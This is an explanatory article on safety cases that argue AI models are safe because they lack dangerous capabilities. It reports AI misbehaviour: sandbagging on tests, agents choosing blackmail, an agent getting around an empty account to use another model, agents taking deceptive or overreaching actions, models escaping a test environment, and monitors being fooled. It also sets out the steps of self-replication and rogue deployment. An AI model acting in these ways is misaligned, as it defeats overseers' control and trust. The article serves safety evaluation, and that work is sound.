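# Safety cases that rest on what an AI model cannot do

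## What does it mean to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable?

An inability argument is a case for treating an AI model as safe because it lacks a capability it would need to cause serious harm, even if nobody tried to stop it. A developer might argue that a chatbot cannot help an amateur break into a power station's computers because it is too poor at finding security flaws. The argument does not depend on the model behaving well or its users having good intentions, because it concerns only whether an attempt to cause harm would succeed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) described this reasoning as the core of AI safety cases up to that time.

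### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs up those steps with evidence. The UK first formally introduced the method in 1965, for its nuclear industry (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's spread to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that a company following fixed design rules had thought through the safety of its whole system. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the company persuades them otherwise. Test results are not enough unless the company also explains why they show that the system is safe.

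Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the scope covers the model itself, who can use it (here, anyone with a free online account) and how long the case holds. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Arguments break that objective into smaller claims, and evidence such as test reports and expert consultation supports the smallest of them. The case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools or memory), and for some further training. Once the model has gained more than that, the developer must write a new case.

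Researchers disagree about whether to state the objective as a number. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period the case covers, which they call the "deployment window". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, prefer a threshold in words, because they think nobody can yet derive a risk figure from test results as rigorously as a number would suggest.

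Goemans and colleagues also worked out an inability case for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch of the case deals with known kinds of attack. The developer picks the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous on harder ones. In one such route, the model helps a person without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators cannot test this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that failing them indicates inability to do the dangerous task. Here the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden token. This branch rests on evidence that the model does not raise a non-expert's performance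 to the apprentice's level. The developer should also write down defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the case if they held. An obvious defeater is that the exercises are too unlike real networks.

Evaluators cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so in the branch for new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case. Their case therefore does not rest on inability alone, although they present it as an inability argument. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, object to this branch in particular because it has no argument connecting its claim to the evidence.

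They also object more broadly to how AI developers approach safety. Aircraft are safe, they argue, mainly because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of the reason. AI developers tend to finish the model first and then look for faults. That is a fair description of most inability arguments, but the difference is partly due to the technology. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), nobody engineers a model's capabilities line by line, and developers discover them after training. A developer could change the training to keep a dangerous capability out, as Feakins and colleagues suggest, but would still have to test the model to learn whether the change had worked.

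### The robber and the diamond

Inability is one of four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. They explain all four with a robber, who stands for the AI system, and the theft of a diamond, which stands for the catastrophe. In the inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond is safe even on an open table. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe because of the walls, and the argument is one of control. Control would apply to a model that might manage to develop a weapon with free use of the internet, but that works under monitoring or in an isolated computing environment.

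A robber might also be free and able to take the diamond, but leave it alone because he does not steal. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness. To argue that a model is trustworthy, a developer would have to show that it behaves as intended across a wide variety of situations and will continue to do so in situations that no tester tried. Or the owner may know little about the robber and rely on the head of a security firm, who says the diamond is safe. This is deference, which for Clymer and colleagues means relying on an AI adviser credible enough to judge whether other AI systems are dangerous.

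Inability and control arguments both depend on the model being too weak, either to cause the harm or to get past the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the same categories to models that manipulate people, concludes that both arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in order as models improve, starting with inability. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit. *Safety cases at AISI*, an early statement by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, made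 a similar argument about irreversible loss of human control. It said that capability tests were enough for the models of that time because those models could not cause such a loss, but that more capable models might need other arguments. The sketches in the institute's *Safety Cases* series have appeared in much the same order, with the cyber inability template in December 2024, a control case in January 2025 and an alignment case in May 2025.

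### Where inability enters the risk

Balesni and colleagues place inability within a calculation of risk. Their subject is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and they set aside misuse by people. They write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

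Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance that the model can scheme at 0.5, the chance that it will if it can at 0.1, and the chance that harm follows at 0.02. The estimated risk is the product of the three, 0.001, or one in a thousand. If further tests lowered the last figure to 0.0002, the estimated risk would fall a hundredfold, even if the developer learned nothing new about the model's goals. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning, and warn that real figures of this kind would very likely be badly calibrated.

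A developer can use inability to argue that either of two factors in the product is low. A developer who argues *scheming inability* claims that the model is unlikely to be able to scheme, because it lacks the necessary situational awareness or strategic reasoning. A developer who argues *harm inability* grants that the model might scheme, but claims that harm is unlikely to follow because the model is too poor at the things a schemer would need, such as hacking or sabotage. Control lowers that same probability of harm by restricting the model. The chance that a model able to scheme will do so depends on alignment, the effort to give models the goals their developers intend. Balesni and colleagues thought that a safety case could not yet rest mainly on alignment, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong alignment argument.

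Harm inability concerns the probability of harm *given that the model schemes*. A scheming model would have a reason to fail dangerous-capability tests on purpose, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a scheming model cannot cause harm, unless the developer has a separate reason to think that the model did its best.

### Incapable in which setting?

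Researchers define inability differently. Clymer and colleagues set a strict standard, under which the model must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically end up in, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. It must be harmless even if the developer published its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and removed every restriction. Goemans and colleagues similarly describe a system that is not capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards".

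Balesni and colleagues are more permissive, writing that inability can be absolute or limited to a given deployment setting. Their example is a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that a company uses only as a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), without a scratchpad in which to write out its reasoning. Such a model might read thousands of messages a day, but it would have no way to persuade anyone because it could only label each one as spam or not spam.

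This model fails the standard of Clymer and colleagues but can pass that of Balesni and colleagues. It fails the first because anyone who got hold of the weights could set it to writing letters to politicians, so a developer would need a control argument, which requires secure weights. The strict version is more useful to a developer who can meet it, because it still holds if someone steals the model or a user strips out the safeguards. The limited version holds only while the setting stays the same, and an engineer could quickly invalidate it by connecting the classifier to an email account. It also blurs the line between inability and control, since one reviewer may see the missing scratchpad as a fact about the product and another as a restriction that somebody has to maintain. Whether the case is labeled inability or control matters less than whether it identifies the missing scratchpad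 as something that safety depends on.

The classifier lacks an affordance, which is something a model's surroundings let it do or use, such as a tool, a password, internet access or the right to change code. Unlike a capability, an affordance depends on where the model is deployed. A locksmith who has left his tools at home has the capability to open the door but lacks the affordance. Balesni and colleagues caution against relying on missing affordances as models become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous model could gain them without the deployer intending it.

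### Rogue agents and insiders

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. A rogue agent is one that runs without its developer's permission or safeguards, so it has to obtain and keep its own resources without being caught. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that survives and copies itself on the internet at a profit until it has built up significant funds. Their strict definition of inability suits this threat well, because a rogue agent is assumed to be free of the developer's restrictions.

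An insider threat is harm that a model does inside an authorised deployment, through access that its developer or deployer gave it. A bookkeeper who pays the company's suppliers could similarly slip in an invoice of her own, because she already has access to the money. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case of this type, in which a fictional company wants an AI agent to write product code for robots that work alongside people, and has to consider that the agent might be scheming. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary of the research by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that AI agents in simulated companies have chosen blackmail and corporate espionage to reach their goals or preserve their autonomy. Inability is harder to argue for insider threats, because the deployer has already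 given the model much of what a rogue agent would have to obtain for itself.

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* draws a similar division in computer security, between security against insiders and security against outsiders. Its example of security against outsiders is how Facebook protects itself from its users, with fixed, automated restrictions that should hold whatever a user does. A company can hardly restrict its own programmers this way, because they need to change the system to do their jobs. The same is true of an AI agent that does a programmer's work.

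A model can also go from insider to rogue. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from the AI control group Redwood Research, considers scheming models that write software inside an AI company. The access they need for the job could help them move their weights out of the data centre and onto hardware the company does not control. It could also help them run an unauthorised copy inside the company's own data centre, which Redwood Research considers an underrated possibility. The developer would be paying for the computing used by an internal copy, whereas a copy on outside hardware would have to find a way to pay for its own.

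## When does a missing capability justify deploying a model?

Every inability argument has the same basic form:

1. Harm H requires capability C.
2. The model lacks C in this deployment, and would still lack it after any modification the developer can foresee.
3. Therefore, the model cannot bring about H.

Suppose the harm is the theft of a hospital's patient records, and the capability is finding a security flaw in the hospital's software. If a thief needs such a flaw and the model cannot find one, the model cannot steal the records. The premise that the model cannot find a flaw also covers modified versions of the model, because people keep improving a model after its release.

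The argument can fail in two ways even if the model lacks the capability. First, there may be another route to the harm. The model could get in without a software flaw by writing an email that tricks a nurse into giving up her password. Second, somebody else may supply the capability. For example, a criminal may already know of a flaw and want the model only to find the records once he is inside. The first premise is still true in that case, because the theft required a flaw, but the model didn't have to find it.

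A developer can rule out a route to harm by showing that the model lacks just one capability the route requires. A model that can do four steps of a five-step attack may still fail because of the fifth. But the developer has to rule out every route. If there are twenty ways to steal a hospital's records, ruling out nineteen leaves the hospital exposed. Much of the difficulty is therefore in knowing how many routes exist, which testing the model does not show.

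The model must also lack the capability, not merely refuse to use it. Lee and colleagues blur this distinction in one of their templates, which claims that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" but supports this partly with safety training that makes the system refuse harmful requests. A system that refuses such requests may still be able to answer them, and further training can undo the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss before publishing its weights. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and it almost stopped refusing while keeping its performance on general tests.

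### From routes to tests

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six claims that a developer would have to support. The developer starts with a red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker. The team lists strategies that users or the AI system could follow to cause harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks to stand in for those strategies. Clymer and colleagues give three illustrations:

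| Harm | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly |
| An AI system acquires destructive power on its own | It copies itself across the internet at a profit until it has large funds | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs |
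| An AI system steals the weights of a more powerful, misaligned system | It breaks into the developer's servers through the network | Find weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

A system that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account cannot earn money there, but it might still earn money through fraud. Failure on a proxy task like this is good evidence that a system cannot carry out dangerous strategies only if those strategies need the same skill or a harder one.

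The third claim is that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task. Clymer and colleagues favour supervised fine-tuning, in which the red team does the task and trains the system to imitate them. A system that still fails probably cannot do the task, at least by the method the red team demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its successes, is weaker evidence of inability because a system that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

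All of this depends on the fourth claim, that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when this claim holds. Fine-tuning might miss a capability because the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or because the system is better at a method nobody demonstrated.

The system must also continue to lack the dangerous capability for as long as the safety case applies. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that keeps learning after release and fills the gaps in its knowledge of biological weapons through hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A developer can keep testing such a system and withdraw it if it improves too much, but this works only while the weights are secure. Alternatively, the developer can forecast how much the system will improve and show that it will still be well short of dangerous.

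The last claim is that the red team finds strategies about as well as the system itself and the people who might misuse it. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some strategies. They suggest that the developer work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are, and then argue that the red team can compete with them. This is probably the weakest of the six claims, because nobody can count the strategies a red team missed, whereas a failed test at least produces a score.

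Outsiders can help find gaps in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, alongside the safety case, reviewers read a "risk case" in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They borrow the term from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed it after studying the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also calls for outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

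Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability tests highly, but with conditions. "Strong" practicality means that a leading AI company could do the work within a year without fundamental research. In their explanation, they lower this rating to "moderate - strong" because establishing when fine-tuning can be relied on might take significant research. "Strong" maximum strength means that the argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. This requires a system that is far from dangerous, and their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

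### What the user brings

In a misuse case, a person uses the model to cause harm, so what matters is what the person and the model can do together. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything that helps them reach it, including expertise, money, materials and staff. They already have some of these, and the model may add others. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may be more useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

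A developer therefore cannot rule out a biological attack on the grounds that a language model cannot do physical work, because the user may be able to do it. CSIS describes two studies that show how much the user's own skills matter. In one, people without expertise who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people attempted laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. A developer could cite the laboratory trial as evidence that those models did not give novices enough help, but it is much weaker evidence about an experienced laboratory technician, who has the practical skill and may be missing only the protocol.

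*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) formally sets out the logical point behind this. A party is unable to ensure an outcome if, whatever it does, the others could act in a way that prevents the outcome. In Wang's example, two agents each choose *a* or *b*, and the outcome occurs only if both choose *a*. Neither agent can ensure it, because the other might choose *b*, but it still occurs if both happen to choose *a*. An outcome that a party cannot ensure can therefore still happen, and Wang warns against treating a system's inability to guarantee harm as a complete safety guarantee.

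A model that cannot cause a harm by itself may still be able to cause it together with a user. It would be too strong to claim that no user could cause the harm with the model, since some people can do so without any model. Misuse cases therefore usually compare what a person can do with the model and what the same person can do without it. The difference is called *uplift*.

### The cyber template from claim to evidence

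Goemans and colleagues build their cyber template around uplift. For known kinds of attack, the argument runs from a general claim down to a test result:

- Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- The model would not give uplift to attackers who use known methods, in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- In particular, it would not give uplift to a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
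- With the model's help, a technical non-expert would not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
- In tests, performance stayed below that level, and the evaluators made a sufficient effort to bring out the model's abilities.

Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven levels, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The second level is the technical non-expert, who might be a data analyst or an engineer, with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. The third is the apprentice, who has the same money and time but also one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The model gives uplift if it lets an attacker perform as well as someone at a higher level.

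To use this definition, evaluators need to know how people at each level perform without the model. Suppose non-experts with ordinary internet search solve 15 per cent of the exercises, and apprentices solve 40 per cent. If non-experts who also have the model solve 22 per cent, the model has helped them but not made them as good as apprentices, so there is no uplift by the template's definition and the claim holds.

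Goemans and colleagues describe several ways to run the tests. In a human uplift study, volunteers attempt the exercises with the model's help, which directly measures what a person and the model can do together. Such studies are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers would. In an automated test, the model works through the exercises as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. Automated tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model that hacks better than the attacker does.

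The developer also has to justify each step down the list, explaining why these scenarios are the right ones to examine, why the exercises predict success against real infrastructure and why the scores correspond to the right levels of skill. Goemans and colleagues record a defeater, meaning a reason the step might not hold, for several of these steps. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios may be incomplete. A company eager to release its model also has an incentive to choose exercises that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities on the list of scenarios and having outsiders check the choice of exercises.

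Examining only the easiest scenarios is harder to defend. It assumes that a model that fails at simple attacks will also fail at sophisticated ones, which is reasonable for people but less so for language models, whose skills are uneven. After fine-tuning, for instance, gpt-oss scored above a human expert baseline on written questions about biological threats but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A team of skilled attackers may also need the model for only one thing, so the model may not add most in the scenario that is easiest for a novice.

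Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it has gaps. They define uplift in terms of skill, so their definition misses an expert who uses the model to attack two hundred companies in the time it used to take to attack one. They also left out AI systems that carry out attacks on their own, which they considered speculative in 2024. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's account, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The template also covers little about the developer as an organisation, although it accepts an audit of the company's quality management as indirect evidence of thorough testing. A companion article, the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says that a full case might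 also have to show that the company has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

Another omission is any measure of confidence, since the template treats each claim as simply true or false. Barrett and colleagues tried to add probabilities to a small part of it with seven components. They found that a developer who wanted to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in every component. If the components are independent and all of them have to hold, the confidence in the conclusion is their product:

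0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95 per cent confidence in each component, the combined confidence would be only about 70 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 95 per cent, especially for claims about the future, and expect high confidence in a whole safety case to be even harder to reach. They add that confidence might be higher if several different lines of argument supported the same claim, because the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

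### How far below the dangerous level?

A developer can allow for some of this doubt by requiring a margin of safety, which is the measured distance between what a model can do and the level at which it would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If that task is a cyberattack and the model can complete only a simple exercise, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the two. A pass-or-fail test of the full attack would be less informative, because a model that narrowly failed would get the same result as one that could not begin.

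The margin has to be large enough to cover both what the evaluators missed and what will change later:

measured score + ability missed in testing + later improvement < dangerous level

In the example above, the dangerous level was the apprentices' 40 per cent, and the non-experts scored 22 per cent with the model, so the margin is 18 points. Suppose the developer thinks better prompting during the tests would have added 5 points, and new tools and fine-tuning could add 8 more over the coming year. That would bring the score to 35 per cent, only 5 points below the dangerous level, so the case fails if the two estimates together are too low by 5 points or more.

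The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small errors begin to matter there. The exercises may not represent real attacks very well, the threshold may be too high, or the model may be sandbagging. A model far below the threshold could still be safe despite moderate errors of this kind. More capable models will need other arguments, such as those about safeguards against misuse, but the institute thinks these will usually contain inability claims too.

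### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights makes several of these problems worse. Anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or recall the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should require precautions at lower capability levels for such models. They argue that a company that keeps its weights private can accept somewhat more capability because safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk, if those measures work.

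A safety case for a model with published weights also has to allow for more later improvement. A developer that controls its model can make a safety case for one year and then write a new one. If the weights are published, the developer might conclude in the new case that the model had become dangerous, but could not withdraw it. The same problem undermines the part of the cyber template that deals with new kinds of attack, because that part relies on monitoring the model and taking it offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that a case for an open model would need more foresight for this reason.

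OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it tested gpt-oss. To find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it for harm themselves. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

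Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. It also scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and without hints it solved none of the simulated network tasks, which require a model to chain many steps together. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

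The cybersecurity result is the more convincing of the two, but most of the failures came from general problems such as poor time management and giving up too early. These problems support an inability argument because they block many routes at once, but if better scaffolding fixed them, all of those routes could open together. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple and that more elaborate versions have improved performance in other studies. They also estimate that the model would solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws.

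In biology the margin is hard to judge, because ranking gpt-oss below o3, and o3 below "High", doesn't show how large the gaps are. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3. OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the dangerous level was no longer remote. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what the model could do, partly because their training data was limited.

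Wallace and colleagues also considered the release of gpt-oss acceptable because other open models already performed at or near its level on most of the biology tests. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. It can hold even for a dangerous model if equally dangerous ones are already available, so it cannot replace an inability argument. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear step up from the last.

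## What must a rogue agent be able to do, and can that be ruled out?

A rogue agent cannot count on anyone to supply its servers or leave it undisturbed. Before it could cause harm on a large scale, it would have to complete a chain of steps:

1. Start running without permission, either as an unauthorised copy inside the developer's data centre or on computers elsewhere.
2. Obtain enough computing power for its work, and money if it has to pay for the computers.
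3. Keep going for weeks or months, replacing machines and accounts as it loses them.
4. Survive once people notice it and try to shut it down.
5. Use what it has built up to cause the harm.

The chain helps a developer who wants to argue inability, because the agent has to complete every step. Its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, where each figure assumes that the agent has got that far. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at every step would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time:

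0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The product also cannot be larger than its smallest factor. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a shutdown, being good at earning money will not raise its overall chance above that. A developer can therefore concentrate on the step the agent is worst at.

This protection can disappear quickly. Most of the steps require shared skills, such as planning ahead and recovering from mistakes, so a new model may be better at all of them at once. An agent that succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete the chain 59 per cent of the time. The chain also offers no protection against harm that doesn't require every step, such as damage an agent can do in an afternoon without earning money or surviving for a month.

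Balesni and colleagues describe how evaluators could turn such a chain into tests. The evaluators would draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows showing which depend on which, and design tasks for each one. From the results, they would estimate how likely the model is to have each capability, and combine these estimates into a probability for the capability at the top of the graph. For a rogue agent, the top capability might be keeping itself running against the developer's wishes, and one of the capabilities it depends on might be opening a cloud-computing account.

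In practice, evaluators rarely draw the graph or write down the probabilities. The graph would have to contain every capability that could lead to the harm, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for making sure it does. The tests must also cover the whole graph, unless failure on the existing tests is a good predictor of failure on tests nobody has written.

### When an agent can find its own tools

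A developer might argue that an agent cannot do something because it hasn't been given the means. On this argument, an agent cannot rent a server without a bank account, or even look for one without an internet connection.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks something is sometimes sound. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which could not process audio. Anyone who knew its architecture and training data could work this out without a test, and GPT-2 had no means of changing either. Lacking a bank account is different, because a bank account is an affordance and an agent that is good at using computers may be able to open one. This is why Balesni and colleagues add a caveat about autonomous systems. An agent that can do more for itself is better able to acquire the affordances it lacks, so their absence is weaker evidence of what it will be unable to do later.

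80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a small example of this. Testers told Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account they supplied had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. A safety case that relied on the empty account to keep the agent from using another model would have failed.

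A developer who relies on a missing affordance has to explain why the agent could not acquire it. If the agent lacks the skill, the argument still rests on inability, and the developer can test for that skill. If a barrier stops the agent, the argument has become a control argument, and the developer needs evidence that the barrier works.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests some of the skills an agent would need to acquire resources for itself. It measures autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can keep replicating across the internet. The tasks cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and persisting there. In one task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. In another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud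 provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. In 2023, a developer could have argued that models were unable to replicate because they failed almost every task. Two years later, a developer would have had to identify which part of the process was still too hard for them.

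A 60 per cent average does not mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating. Suppose a model succeeds 95, 90, 40 and 15 per cent of the time on the four parts. Its average is 60 per cent, but its chance of completing all four in a row is only about 5 per cent:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05

A model that scored 60 per cent on every part would have the same average and a 13 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but the institute did find an uneven pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep their access. An inability argument about those models should therefore rest on the later steps.

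The UK AI Security Institute warns that all these tasks are simpler than the real actions they represent, and that a model that succeeds in the test might fail outside it. A real agent would have to take several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. For these reasons, the institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

That caveat makes the 60 per cent less alarming, but it gives a developer little evidence of inability. Easy proxy tasks are most useful when the model fails them. Once models pass most of them, a safety case needs harder tests or another argument. The institute also reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. This is encouraging, but it concerns models' tendencies, so it cannot support a claim about their abilities.

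### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

More recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

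Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting or answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on which non-public facts METR could publish, and then wrote the public report. METR assessed what was running inside each company, whether or not the public would ever use it, while most outside testing focuses on one model at the time of its release.

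METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. An inability argument is mainly about means. Motive is a matter of alignment, and opportunity depends largely on control.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. On motive, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

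#### What the agents could and could not do

METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on the companies' accounts of how they used agents. On tasks where progress is easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

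A likely reason is that the tasks provide different feedback. An agent recreating a program can run its version, compare the output with the original and try again. An agent hiding from its developer may not learn that someone has noticed it until it is too late, and one mistake can end the attempt. The early steps of the rogue agent's chain are more like the programming task, while persistence and surviving a shutdown are more like hiding. An agent could therefore do weeks of skilled engineering and still be bad at evading its developer.

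Some of METR's results support this explanation. 80,000 Hours reports that agents that tried to avoid monitoring made obvious mistakes, including giving incoherent justifications. METR also collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Since these models could not reliably recognise a good strategy, they would probably have found it even harder to invent one.

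The agents also looked weak at earning money. In one experiment, Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. This is useful evidence about an agent that has to pay for its own servers, but four runs are too few to rule out an occasional success.

Inside an AI company, however, the agent may not need money. METR found that agents could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could access, set up other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. The company would pay for the computing power, so the agents could skip earning money, the step at which they looked especially incapable. A small internal deployment was therefore plausible, even though a self-supporting business on the internet was not.

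#### An inability that depends on somebody looking

METR also tested whether Anthropic's monitoring could catch a misaligned model, by having one of its researchers spend three weeks inside the company acting as one. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but METR adds that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors can read that reasoning, so METR thought the models of the time would find it very hard to do what he had done. The researcher expected monitoring to catch a misaligned model within days, or at most weeks.

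In its summary of the findings, METR says that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is weaker than a strict inability claim, which has to hold even if nobody tries to stop the model. METR's claim depends on the company investigating and then making the shutdown a priority. The agents' poor stealth makes those efforts likely to succeed, but it may be enough to keep a rogue deployment hidden if the company doesn't investigate.

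80,000 Hours describes the same change. It says that until 2026, companies could confidently claim that agents were too unreliable to carry out a rogue deployment, regardless of their goals or opportunities. That claim now depends at least partly on companies taking active countermeasures.

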